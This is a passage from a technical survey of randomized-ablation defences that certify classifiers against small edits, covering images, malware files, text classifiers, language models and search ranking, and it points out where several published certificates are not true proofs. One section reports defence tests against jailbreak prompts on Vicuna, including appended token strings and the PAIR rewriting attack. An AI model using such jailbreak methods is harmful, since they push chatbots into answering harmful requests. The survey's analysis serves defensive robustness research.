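Levine and Feizi were surprised to find severe overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what distinguishes the classes. Fresh ablations ought to protect against this. With 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, a CIFAR-10 picture has more than 10⁸⁵ possible copies, so the network almost certainly never trains on the same one twice. The table shows how often their base classifier, ResNet18, labelled single copies correctly, and how often the vote was correct.

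| Pixels kept | Copies of training images | Copies of test images | Vote on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.2% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| 50 | 96.6% | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| 75 | 99.3% | 74.1% | 78.3% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 83.2% | 85.2% |

The likely reason is that a few pixels are enough to identify an image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a single colour pixel can take almost 17 million values. A network that has memorised the images can identify one from almost any 50 of its pixels and output its label, even if that selection of pixels did not appear in training.

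With 50 pixels kept, the larger ResNet50 correctly classified 96.9% of training copies and 69.5% of test copies, a slightly smaller gap than ResNet18's.

Overfitting makes certificates smaller, but they remain valid because the defender counts votes on the input being certified. With 50 pixels kept, an image whose correct label wins 96.6% of the vote is certified against 12 changed pixels, but the median on test images was seven. A designer who estimated vote shares from training images would therefore expect much larger certificates than the deployed system could issue.

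### Copies that carry no sign of the class

The training loop gives every copy the label of the complete input, even if nothing in the copy supports it. Suppose a chunk of a harmful program contains only zeros. The loop labels it "harmful" and labels an identical chunk from a harmless program "harmless". The classifier can't get both right, so it does best by giving all such chunks their more common label. If the uninformative chunks differ slightly, as icons do, the classifier can also memorise each one's label, which doesn't help with new files.

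Random removal causes less of this label noise on long inputs, because the bytes it keeps come from all over the file and usually include some evidence. The noise is a bigger problem for chunks. If 700 of the million-byte program's 1,954 chunks show signs of harm and the base classifier labels the rest "harmless" by default, the vote is 1,254 to 700 for "harmless".

If the base classifier can abstain on those chunks, the vote is 700 to 0 for "harmful". A patch can still reduce the lead by at most two votes for each chunk it touches, since changing an abstention to a vote for the rival reduces it by only one. A patch that touches up to 349 chunks, or about 178,000 bytes, therefore cannot change the result. Levine and Feizi used a threshold in this way for black strips of handwritten digits, where a strip votes for a class only if the network's score for that class is high enough.

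### RanMASK and pretrained language models

BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict masked words, but with only about 15% of each text masked. A useful certificate requires masking far more, so the models need further training on heavily masked examples.

Zeng and colleagues brought randomized ablation to text in May 2021 with a method called RanMASK. They trained RoBERTa with the loop above and tested it on the AG-News items and on SST-2, a collection of positive and negative film-review sentences. They certified 1,000 test examples from each, using 5,000 masked copies per text. The radii are the medians they report, measured in words.

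| Words masked | AG-News: clean accuracy, radius | SST-2: clean accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2%, 1 | 91.2%, 1 |
| 60% | 95.7%, 2 | 84.3%, 1 |
| 70% | 94.5%, 2 | 83.3%, 2 |
| 80% | 92.0%, 3 | 81.4%, 2 |
| 90% | 91.1%, 5 | 49.6%, none |

Zeng and colleagues could not train a working classifier for SST-2 at 90% masking, where accuracy was no better than chance. In their example, "love" is the only positive word in a review, so 90% of the masked copies lack it, but the training loop still labels them all "positive". A 19-word sentence also keeps only about two words at this rate. News items have more words that indicate the topic, so some usually remain.

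Light masking may even improve accuracy on long texts. On the IMDB film reviews, masking 30% of the words raised clean accuracy from 91.5% to 93.0%, though the gain is small enough to be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that masking keeps the model from relying on words with little bearing on the sentiment.

### Why RanMASK's certificates are not proofs

Levine and Feizi's condition treats every copy that contains a changed position as lost. Zeng and colleagues point out that the winner can't lose votes it never had. They define β as the winner's share among the copies of the original text that keep at least one changed position. The winner then loses at most β · Δ, and its label is safe if

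*p* − β · Δ > 0.5,

where *p* is its vote share. This is correct, and it is easier to satisfy than Levine and Feizi's condition whenever β is below one.

However, β depends on which words the attacker changes. The defender doesn't know which words those are, so a proof has to use the largest β over all possible choices. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged β over randomly chosen positions. They found that the average was almost identical to *p* and used *p* in its place in all their experiments.

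The close match follows from symmetry, so it is not evidence about the worst case. If the changed positions are random, every copy is equally likely to contain one of them, so the copies that do are a fair sample of all copies and the winner's average share among them is exactly *p*. But attackers look for the words that matter most instead of choosing at random.

The ten-token message from earlier shows how the rule can fail. Each copy keeps three tokens, so 36 of the 120 copies contain the fourth. Suppose "harmful" wins 90 votes, or 75%, including all 36 from copies with the fourth token. RanMASK's test uses 0.75 for β and gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is above one half, so it certifies the message against any one change. But β is 1 for the fourth token, because every copy that contains it votes "harmful". If an attacker replaces that token, all 36 votes can switch, and "harmful"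 loses with 54 votes of 120.

With β set to 1, the message would need 97 votes for a certificate, but RanMASK's rule requires only 86. In a 40-word text with four words kept, the rule adds one word to the radius at a vote share of 75% or 90%. When Huang and colleagues retrained RanMASK for *CERT-ED*, its median radii on AG-News at 80% and 90% masking were each one word below Zeng and colleagues' figures. Dropping the correction would lower the medians by about that much, though differences in training could also explain the gap. The published medians of five words for AG-News and two for SST-2 are therefore estimates of robustness rather than guarantees.

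A defender could make the idea logically sound by recording which positions each winning copy kept. If the positions kept by the 90 winning copies in the example were spread evenly, each token would occur in 27 of them. Changing any one token could then affect at most 27 votes, leaving at least 63, so the certificate would be valid. For larger attacks, the defender would have to check every set of positions an attacker could change, such as the 780 pairs in a 40-word text, and allow for sampling error in all those counts at once.

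Later work has mostly copied the approximation instead. *MaskPure* (2024) uses it and describes its results as more efficient than RanMASK's because it reached its best median radius, two words, at a lower masking rate, 60%. At that rate, RanMASK also had a median radius of two words, and its accuracy was higher.

### Filling the gaps first

Fine-tuning a large language model is expensive, and impossible for users who can only access the model through a company's interface. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoid fine-tuning by using the model twice. They first ask it to fill in the masked words so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning, then to classify the completed sentence. The prompt includes a few worked examples.

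This leaves Levine and Feizi's proof intact. The filling step counts as part of the base classifier, and it sees only the masked copy. If the masks hide every changed word, the original and the altered text give the same masked copy, so the model completes and classifies both in the same way. (If the model picks its words at random, the two have the same chance of each label, which is enough.)

When few words remain, filling in the masks can easily change the sentence's meaning, so the method instead removes the mask tokens and classifies the remaining words. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) switch to this approach at 60% masking in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. Beyond that point, the model receives the same kind of shortened text as with random deletion, but the certificate still covers only substitutions.

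Both papers test Alpaca, an open language model trained to follow instructions. On SST-2, its clean accuracy was 89% without a defence, 84% with plain masking and 90% with filling. On AG-News, the figures were 85%, 82% and 84%. Compared with plain masking, filling raised certified accuracy against changes to 5% of the words by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG-News. These are probably relative gains, since the papers also report a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as 13.2%.

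RanMASK also ran on an untuned Alpaca in this comparison, so the results show that filling helps a model with no training on masked text, but not that it can replace such training. The certificates use RanMASK's procedure, including the approximation for β, so, like RanMASK's, they are not proofs. Filling also adds a model call for every copy.

Ji and colleagues also tried the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. They used Vicuna and issued no certificates for this task. One test used prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, each with a computed string of tokens added. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna refused 86% of these prompts, and filling the gaps raised this to 100%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. When many words are missing, the model may answer that it doesn't understand, which Ji and colleagues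 don't count as a refusal.

Filling helped less when the attacker could adapt to the defence. Without a defence, Vicuna refused 28% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. At a masking rate of 30%, it refused 66% with plain masking and 68% with filling.

### CluCERT

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to make filling more reliable and do it with less computation. Their method has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps only a fixed number from the top. It then makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing random words with similar ones from WordNet, a database of English synonyms, and other word lists. Another program groups the copies by meaning. Only copies in the largest group count toward the vote, on the theory that copies whose meaning has drifted will fall into smaller groups.

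Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, without access to its parameters. Besides the news items and film reviews, they certified answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives average radii, measured in words. All the methods used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Filling by the language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
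| *CluCERT* without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of the improvement over RanMASK comes from the synonyms, and grouping by meaning adds about 0.1 words. Looking up synonyms also avoids calling a language model to fill the gaps, and Wang and colleagues report that *CluCERT* is about 6.8 times as fast.

These radii guarantee even less than RanMASK's. Like RanMASK's, the certificate replaces a worst-case factor with the vote share, which assumes that the base classifier's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps a changed word. That assumption fails when the attacker picks a decisive word. The radius also applies only to the shortened text, while the attacker edits the full text. Changing one word of the full text might alter the ranking and so replace several words of the shortened text.

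The synonyms also violate a requirement of the proof, that the replacement for a hidden word depend only on the words that remain visible. Looking up synonyms requires the hidden word itself. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the replacements for that position change too, so the original and altered texts no longer share the copies on which the proof depends. Grouping also makes each copy's vote depend on the other copies, because a change that makes a different group the largest can discard votes from copies the attacker did not alter. Wang and colleagues' proof that grouping enlarges the radius assumes that grouping raises the winner's share, and does not address this possibility.

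### RobustMask and search results

*RobustMask* applies masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a web page to raise its ranking. The certificate is meant to guarantee that no document ranked below the top *K* can enter it after a limited number of word changes.

The base model, BERT, is trained on queries that each come with two randomly masked documents, and it learns to predict which document is more relevant. When ranking, it scores many masked copies of each document and averages the scores. On MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries with passages averaging 58 words, this training barely affected ordinary search quality. With 60% of the words masked, mean reciprocal rank, which averages the reciprocal of the first relevant result's rank and counts only the top ten results, fell from 34.3% to 34.1%. CertDR, an earlier certified defence that covers only synonym swaps, lowered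 it to 31.9%.

*RobustMask* reports certifying the top ten results for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. It also reports certifying over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their words.

The proof does not support these figures. A document's average score can rise by at most β · Δ, where β is now the average score of the altered copies that keep a changed word. The defender has never seen the altered document, so the only safe value for β is 1, the highest possible score. *RobustMask* instead estimates β from random positions, much as RanMASK does.

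The printed formula also multiplies the limit by the probability of drawing one particular set of kept words, although Δ already accounts for those probabilities. A 58-word passage with 60% of its words masked has about 9 × 10¹⁵ such sets, so the limit is too small by that factor. Almost any difference in score would then certify a ranking, even against a complete rewrite of the lower document. The published results are much weaker than that, so the experiments may have used a different formula.

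A correct version would certify much less. If an attacker changes 17 of a passage's 58 words (about 30%) and each copy keeps only six words, the overlap probability is 88.9%. The tenth result's place would then be guaranteed only if it scored at least 0.889 higher than the eleventh on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring search results rarely differ by that much.

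## Setting how much of the input to remove

Keeping more of the input makes the base classifier's labels more accurate, but it also lets the same attack reach more of the copies.

Levine and Feizi measured both effects on handwritten digits by keeping between 5 and 100 of the 784 pixels and training a base classifier for each setting. The table shows some of their results. The third column, calculated from their formula for Δ, is the largest radius certifiable even with a unanimous vote.

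| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 101 | none |
| 10 | 74.9% | 52 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 26 | 3 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 17 | 7 |
| 40 | 96.3% | 13 | 8 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 11 | 8 |
| 50 | 97.2% | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 8 | 7 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 5 | 4 |

Accuracy rises all the way down the table, but the median radius peaks at eight pixels and then falls. With 20 pixels kept, a median radius of three means the correct label won only about 57% to 60% of the vote on the median image. With 45 kept, it won about 88% to 91%. Keeping still more pixels adds few votes because the vote share can't exceed 100%, while the number of copies the attacker can affect continues to grow.

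CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. The median radius is six when 25 of the 1,024 pixels are kept, peaks at seven with 50 or 75 pixels, and falls to four with 150. Even with 150 pixels kept, clean accuracy is about eight percentage points below the 93% of an undefended network of the same type.

### The ceiling on the radius

For random deletion, the largest possible radius has a simple formula. A label that wins every vote is guaranteed a share of *p*^*r* after *r* edits, where *p* is the deletion probability. It needs half the vote, so *r* can be at most

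⌊log 0.5 / log *p*⌋.

At least half the copies must be free of the attacker's changes. When copies keep only a small share of the input, the ceiling is roughly 0.69 divided by that share, so halving the share doubles the ceiling. The ceiling does not depend on the base classifier or the length of the input.

The next table compares this ceiling with the results Huang and colleagues report for *RS-Del* on Sleipnir2, which has about 42,000 training programs and 14,000 test programs. Without the defence, the detector had a clean accuracy of 98.9%.

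| Bytes deleted | Ceiling | Median certified radius | Median radius as a share of the file | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 0.002% | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 0.005% | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 0.056% | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 0.227% | 83.7% |

The medians are at the ceiling or just below it. At 99.5% deletion, the median is one byte below the ceiling because of sampling. Huang and colleagues estimated each vote share from 4,000 copies, and even if all 4,000 agree, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is at least about 99.925%. That is enough to certify 137 bytes but not quite enough for 138. At 99.9% deletion, a radius of 688 bytes corresponds to three or four dissenting copies in 4,000.

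On these programs, the removal rate sets the typical radius, and the base classifier determines how much accuracy the defender loses to achieve it. Accuracy hardly changes between 90% and 99.5%, so there is little reason to use the lower rates. At 99.9%, the radius is five times as large as at 99.5%, but the detector misclassifies or abstains on about one file in six.

Levine and Feizi's ImageNet results also fit this pattern once misclassified pictures are excluded. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pixels kept, the ceilings are 69, 34 and 17 pixels, and the median radii among correctly classified pictures were 63, 33 and 16. Over all pictures, the medians were 0, 16 and 11, because misclassified pictures count as having a radius of 0 and accuracy with 500 pixels was only 52.75%. A designer who looked only at the overall median would reject the 500-pixel setting, although it is the only one of the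 three that can certify any picture against 50 changed pixels.

### Why accuracy can survive heavy deletion

Surprisingly, a detector can still work with 99.5% of each program missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the vote combines 1,000 copies with different bytes, which together cover most of the file. At 99.5% deletion, the copies together contain over 99% of the bytes, but at 99.9% they contain only about 63%, not "almost all of the file" as Huang and colleagues write. In any case, the base classifier labels each copy separately and can't combine evidence from several. If the only sign of harm were a single byte, at 99.9% deletion it would appear in one copy in a thousand and could affect only that copy's vote.

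Their other suggestions are more convincing. File size, like byte frequencies, can still be estimated after deletion, in this case from the length of the shortened copy. Other evidence occurs in many places, so some of it usually remains. Huang and colleagues also suspect that their programs were easy to classify. The harmful ones came from a public malware archive, and the harmless ones from a Windows 7 machine on which they had installed more than 300 software packages. Files from such different sources may differ in ways that have little to do with whether they are harmful.

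The second collection, VTFeed, supports that suspicion. It contains programs from two weeks of VirusTotal's live feed, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Accuracy was again 98.9% without the defence, but fell to 92.1% with 97% of the bytes deleted and to 86.9% with 99% deleted. The median radii were 22 and 68 bytes, the same as on Sleipnir2. A designer can therefore predict the radius from the removal rate, but has to measure the loss of accuracy on the data the system will face.

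### Long and short inputs

A removal rate that suits long program files can be useless for short texts. The *RS-Del* detector reads at most 2 MB of a program, and keeping 0.5% of that leaves about 10,000 bytes. Keeping 0.5% of a 30-word review leaves 0.15 words on average, and 86% of the ablated copies are blank.

Short programs have a milder version of the problem. A 10,000-byte program keeps about 50 bytes at this rate. To stabilise training, Huang and colleagues kept at least 500 bytes in every training copy, which changes the copies of most programs shorter than 100,000 bytes. They did not apply this minimum when certifying, so the proof still holds, but the base classifier was trained less on copies as short as those it would have to label.

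The length of the copies also limits the share of an input that a certificate can cover. If copies keep an average of *m* elements from an input of length *n*, the certificate can cover changes to at most about 0.69 · *n*/*m* elements. Certifying changes to 1% of an input therefore requires copies of about 69 elements or fewer, however long the input is. Sixty-nine words are often enough to identify the topic of an article, but 69 scattered bytes give much less information about a two-megabyte program. This is why certified radii are larger relative to the input for text than for programs.

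If the same removal rate is used for every input, long texts keep more words than the classifier needs, which makes their certificates smaller than they could be. Short texts may keep too few. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues favoured higher rates for collections of longer texts, but they used one rate for each collection, even though the texts within a collection also vary in length.

### A deletion rate that depends on length

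Huang and colleagues designed *AdaptDel* (2025) to adjust the rate to each text. In their experiments, a text of *n* words has a deletion rate of

max(*p*₀, 1 − *k*/*n*),

where *p*₀ is a minimum rate and *k* is the number of words that a text of average length would keep at that rate. The film reviews in the IMDB collection average 231 words, so a minimum rate of 90% gives a *k* of 23. Reviews of up to 230 words lose 90% of their words. Longer ones keep about 23 words each, so a 460-word review loses 95% and a 920-word review loses 97.5%. The corresponding ceilings are 6, 13 and 27 edits.

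The fixed-rate proof does not cover this scheme, because an attacker who adds or removes a word also changes the deletion rate. Suppose the scheme keeps an average of 27 words from a 300-word article, which is a deletion rate of 91%. Inserting five words raises the rate to 91.15%. Copies that omit all the inserted words could also have come from the original. At a fixed rate of 91%, every such copy would be 0.62 times as likely as before. With the adjusted rate, the change depends on how many words the copy keeps. A copy that keeps 20 words is 0.71 times as likely as before, and one that keeps 35 words is 0.54 times as likely.

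The proof therefore has to allow for the possibility that the winning label got its votes mainly from the longer copies, which have become rarer. It sorts the copies by the number of words they keep and assigns the winning votes to the lengths that have lost the most probability, until it has accounted for the whole vote share. Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. The adjustment makes almost no difference in the example, where a label with 95% of the vote is guaranteed about 59% after the five insertions under either scheme.

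Because the removal rate depends only on the text's length, the proof depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were made, not on which words changed. The algorithm checks every combination of these counts that totals one edit, then two, and so on until the guarantee fails. This search took less than 5% of the running time. If the rate depended on the words, the defender would have to check every possible altered text separately.

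A second version, AdaptDel+, uses training data to set the number of words to keep. It groups the training texts by length and searches within each group for the number that gives the largest radius at a required level of certified accuracy. That level was 40% for the hardest collection and 75% for the others. Because the best deletion rates aren't known before the search, Huang and colleagues first trained the base classifier at random rates between 70% and 99%. The search took 8 to 12 hours per collection on one high-end graphics processor.

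They tested both versions on four English text datasets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. Yelp contains customer reviews sorted into five grades of sentiment. The others are the film reviews, emails and unreliable news from earlier sections. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and the mean certified radius in words, where misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

| Collection (average words) | Undefended | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel+ |
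|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The published table labels the film-review results "SpamAssassin" and the email results "Yelp". The names here follow the paper's other results, which make the mix-up clear.)

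Huang and colleagues say that their methods improve the mean radius by over 50% on average. Compared with the fixed rate, AdaptDel improves it by about 23% on average and AdaptDel+ by about 71%, with almost all of the gain on the emails and unreliable news. On Yelp and IMDB, the gains are concentrated in the longest quarter of the texts, as expected, since the shorter ones have the same rate as before. AdaptDel+ does worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of LUN, possibly because the search for the best rates is unstable.

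As in *CERT-ED*, the AdaptDel paper also counts the texts that each certificate covers, and it reports the counts as base-10 logarithms. For deletion, the count is a lower bound that is at most about ten times too small. For the median email, the logarithm is 38.7 with the fixed rate, 38.8 with AdaptDel and 72.7 with AdaptDel+, which adds the search. The paper describes its best results as an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to about five more edited words. This is because RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, so one more edit to a 228-word email multiplies the number of texts by a few million.

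Much of the advantage of AdaptDel+ comes from removing more words rather than from adapting the rate. Huang and colleagues also ran AdaptDel with different minimum rates:

| Minimum rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%, 0.16 | 94.6%, 0.34 | 98.2%, 0.53 | 99.3%, 0.53 |
| 70% | 65.3%, 0.41 | 91.3%, 1.01 | 98.0%, 1.61 | 99.1%, 1.55 |
| 80% | 63.1%, 0.61 | 90.6%, 1.61 | 98.0%, 3.20 | 98.7%, 2.96 |
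| 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| 95% | 48.4%, 1.41 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 97.7%, 11.58 | 96.2%, 9.64 |

With a minimum deletion rate of 95%, AdaptDel nearly matches the radii of AdaptDel+ on emails and unreliable news and is slightly more accurate. A 90% minimum gives a better test of adapting the rate, because texts of average length or less then lose the same share of their words under both schemes. At that minimum, the mean radius rises by between 14% and 32%, and accuracy falls by at most 1.6 percentage points.

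The table also shows that the loss of accuracy from increasing the radius depends heavily on the task. Raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% adds 11 words to the mean radius for emails and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. For the Yelp reviews, it adds 1.25 words and lowers accuracy by 19.5 points, probably because distinguishing five grades of sentiment depends on details that are usually lost when only a few words remain.

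### Different thresholds for different labels

A defender can also enlarge one label's certificate without removing more of the input, by lowering the share of the vote that label needs, as with the 5% threshold for malware. This shrinks the other label's certificate. In general, a label that needs a share *ν* has a ceiling of ⌊log *ν* / log *p*⌋.

The table shows the results Huang and colleagues obtained on Sleipnir2 when they deleted 99.5% of the bytes and held the false alarm rate at 0.5%.

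| Vote share needed for "harmful" | Ceiling, harmful files | Median radius, harmful files | Median radius, harmless files | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 137 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 459 | 455 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 597 | 578 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 918 | 582 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 1,057 | 506 | 0 | 6.9% |

The share of malware missed hardly changes. With an ordinary majority vote, certifying a radius of 582 bytes would require deleting about 99.9% of each file, and deleting that much cut clean accuracy to 83.7%.

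As the threshold drops below 5%, the ceiling keeps rising but the median does not. Judging from the radii, the median harmful file won about 99.5% of the vote at the 5% threshold, 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%. The likely cause is the limit on false alarms. When one vote in a hundred is enough to flag a file, the base classifier must almost never label a copy of a harmless file harmful, and this strictness makes it miss more copies of harmful files. Large radii are very sensitive to such misses. At the 1% threshold, a vote share of 99.9% would certify about 900 bytes, but 96% certifies fewer than 600.

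A low threshold gives little assurance about an incoming file that the detector labels harmless. At the 5% threshold, the median certificate for such a file guarantees only that every version within ten edits would get the same label.

### Choosing a rate

A designer can use the ceiling to rule out many settings before training. Suppose a spam filter has to withstand any ten word edits, and the emails average 228 words.

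1. **Fix the target radius.** The target should come from the attacks that matter, and from how many edits a text can undergo before its correct label changes. If only one label needs protection, set the thresholds at this point too.

2. **Calculate the largest share that copies can keep.** With majority voting, this is 1 − 0.5^(1/*r*) for a unanimous vote, or 6.7% for ten edits. Few inputs will have a unanimous vote, so it is safer to use 1 − (1.5 − *μ*)^(1/*r*), where *μ* is the vote share that most inputs can be expected to reach. A share of 95% gives 5.8%, or about 13 words of an average email. For 128 byte edits to a program, the two figures are 0.54% and 0.47%.

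3. **Check what remains of short inputs.** A 40-word email would keep about two words. If many inputs are that short, the designer can use a rate that depends on length or accept smaller certificates for them. With chunk voting, the chunk size involves a similar trade-off and needs the same check.

4. **Train at several rates around that limit.** For the emails, these might be 93%, 94%, 95% and 97%. Training one classifier at random rates, as for AdaptDel+, is a cheaper way to compare them.

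5. **Plot clean accuracy against certified accuracy at the target radius.** Certified accuracy is a better guide than the median radius, which can hide a setting that works well for the target. The designer should use validation data, meaning labelled examples kept out of both training and the final test. Training examples give inflated vote shares if the classifier has memorised them. Choosing on the test set makes the final figures look slightly better than they should, and this applies to some published results. Levine and Feizi, for instance, picked 45 pixels from their results on the MNIST test images.

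6. **Choose among the remaining settings.** Any rate that does worse than another on both measures can be dropped. The choice among the rest depends on what an ordinary mistake costs compared with a successful attack.

For the emails, the *AdaptDel* results suggest that a minimum rate of 95% or slightly more would reach the target with almost no loss of accuracy. At the same rate on the Yelp reviews, the mean radius is 1.4 words and the classifier mislabels more than half the reviews, so the designer would have to accept a much smaller target.

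## Counting votes and issuing a certificate

The radius formulas take an input's vote share as given, but with random removal the defender can only estimate it from a sample of copies. An overestimate can produce a false certificate.

### Two samples

Cohen and colleagues devised the usual procedure for added noise. Levine and Feizi adopted it for masking, and Huang and colleagues for deletion.

1. Draw a sample of random copies, have the base classifier label them, and take the most common label as the candidate.
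2. Set those votes aside. Draw a fresh, usually larger sample and count how many copies get the candidate label.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on the label's true vote share that has at most a 5% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain.
5. Otherwise, put the bound into the radius formula in place of the vote share, and return the label with its radius.

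The first sample can be small, since the winning label usually leads by a lot. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies. If the wrong label wins the first sample by chance, it will most likely get less than half the votes in the second, and the classifier will abstain.

Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival label. Cohen and colleagues found this much closer to what happened in practice than an even spread over the other labels, so the assumption weakens the certificate only slightly.

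(The pseudocode that Huang and colleagues print compares the bound with an adjustable offset, which is zero under majority voting. Taken literally, it would never abstain. The right comparison is with the share the label needs, normally one half.)

Using one sample both to choose the label and to bound its share saves time, but it can raise the chance of a false certificate above the permitted 5%. Suppose an input's copies split exactly evenly between two labels, so that neither should be certified, and the defender draws only five copies. If all five agree, the lower bound is 54.9%, which at a deletion probability of 0.995 certifies ten edits. For a label fixed in advance, the chance that all five copies agree with it is 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is within the limit. But if the defender uses the same five copies to choose the label, agreement on either label produces a certificate, and the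 chance of a false one doubles to 6.25%. A defender with two labels could still use a single sample by bounding each label's share at 97.5% confidence instead of 95%.

### From counts to a radius

If *k* of *n* copies get the candidate label, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the vote share at which a count of *k* or more would have exactly a 5% chance. Any smaller share would make such a count less likely. When all *n* copies agree, the bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

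Take a program file, a deletion probability of 0.995 and a second sample of 1,000 copies.

If all 1,000 copies are labelled "harmful", the bound is 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.70%. The radius is log(1.5 − 0.9970) / log 0.995 = 137.1, which rounds down to 137 edits.

If 990 are labelled "harmful", the bound is 98.31%, because a file with that true share would produce 990 or more such votes 5% of the time. The radius is log(1.5 − 0.9831) / log 0.995 = 131.6, or 131 edits. Using the observed 99% would have given 134, but would not have allowed for the chance that the sample overstates the true share.

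Fewer than 527 votes out of 1,000 would not put the bound above one half, and the classifier would abstain.

The next table repeats both calculations for other sample sizes, keeping the observed proportions the same.

| Copies in the second sample | Bound if all agree | Radius | Bound if 99% agree | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.05% | 126 | 95.34% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 137 | 98.31% | 131 |
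| 4,000 | 99.93% | 137 | 98.70% | 133 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 138 | 98.82% | 133 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 138 | 98.95% | 134 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 adds 11 edits to each radius. Increasing it another hundredfold adds only one edit to the first radius and three to the second. The first radius is then 138 edits, the maximum for this deletion rate at any sample size, and reaching it takes 4,226 unanimous votes. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only slightly reduces the radius certified by 1,000 unanimous votes, from 137 edits to 135.

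Added noise behaves differently because the radius it can certify has no upper limit. At 99.9% confidence, Cohen and colleagues' formula requires about 5,100 unanimous votes to certify a radius of three times the noise level, and about 218,000 to certify four times the noise level.

Sample size also matters more when a label needs only a small share of the vote. If 1% of the copies is enough to call a file harmful, the certificate covers 866 edits when all 1,000 copies vote harmful and 721 when 990 do. Ten dissenting copies reduce the certificate by 145 edits instead of six, so a defender who uses such a threshold should draw more copies.

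Approximate bounds can be slightly too high when the vote share is near 100%. For 1,000 unanimous votes, the commonly used Wilson interval gives a lower bound of 99.73%. A file whose true share is just below that would still produce a unanimous sample 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% error rate that a 95% bound allows. The exact bound takes no noticeable extra time to compute, so there is little reason to use an approximation.

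### What "with 95% confidence" covers

The 5% means that if the defender repeated the whole procedure many times on the same file, drawing new random copies each time, at most 5% of the runs would return a bound above the file's true vote share. It does not mean that 5% of attacks within the radius succeed. When the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change the winning label. When the bound is too high, the label may still be safe, because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier.

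The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to a whole test set. Huang and colleagues certified 13,904 test files from their Sleipnir2 collection at this level, so in the worst case a few hundred of those certificates could be wrong.

A defender who wants all the certificates to be right at once, with 95% confidence, can divide the 5% chance of error by the number of files. Each certificate then has to hold with 99.9996% confidence. With 1,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the radius only from 137 to 133, and with 4,000 the radius stays at 137.

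If the aim is only to report a reliable certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues have a less demanding correction. Suppose the procedure certifies a fraction *Y* of *m* test inputs as correct at some radius, and each certificate has a failure chance of α. Then, with confidence 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

[*Y* − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/*m*) − ln(1/ρ)/(3*m*)] / (1 − α).

The α inside the brackets allows for the expected number of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the possibility of more than expected. For Huang and colleagues' certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, with α and ρ both 5%, the formula gives 90.0%. Published figures seldom include this correction, but it makes little difference on large test sets.

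### The cost per input

Most of the computation for a certificate goes into running the base classifier on thousands of ablated copies of the input. The table gives the number of copies and the time per input.

| Source and method | Copies per input | Confidence | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, added noise, ImageNet | 100 + 100,000 | 99.9% | 110 s |
| Cohen and colleagues, added noise, CIFAR-10 | 100 + 100,000 | 99.9% | 15 s |
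| Huang and colleagues, 95% of bytes masked | 1,000 + 4,000 | 95% | 54 s |
| Huang and colleagues, 95% of bytes deleted | 1,000 + 4,000 | 95% | 17 s |
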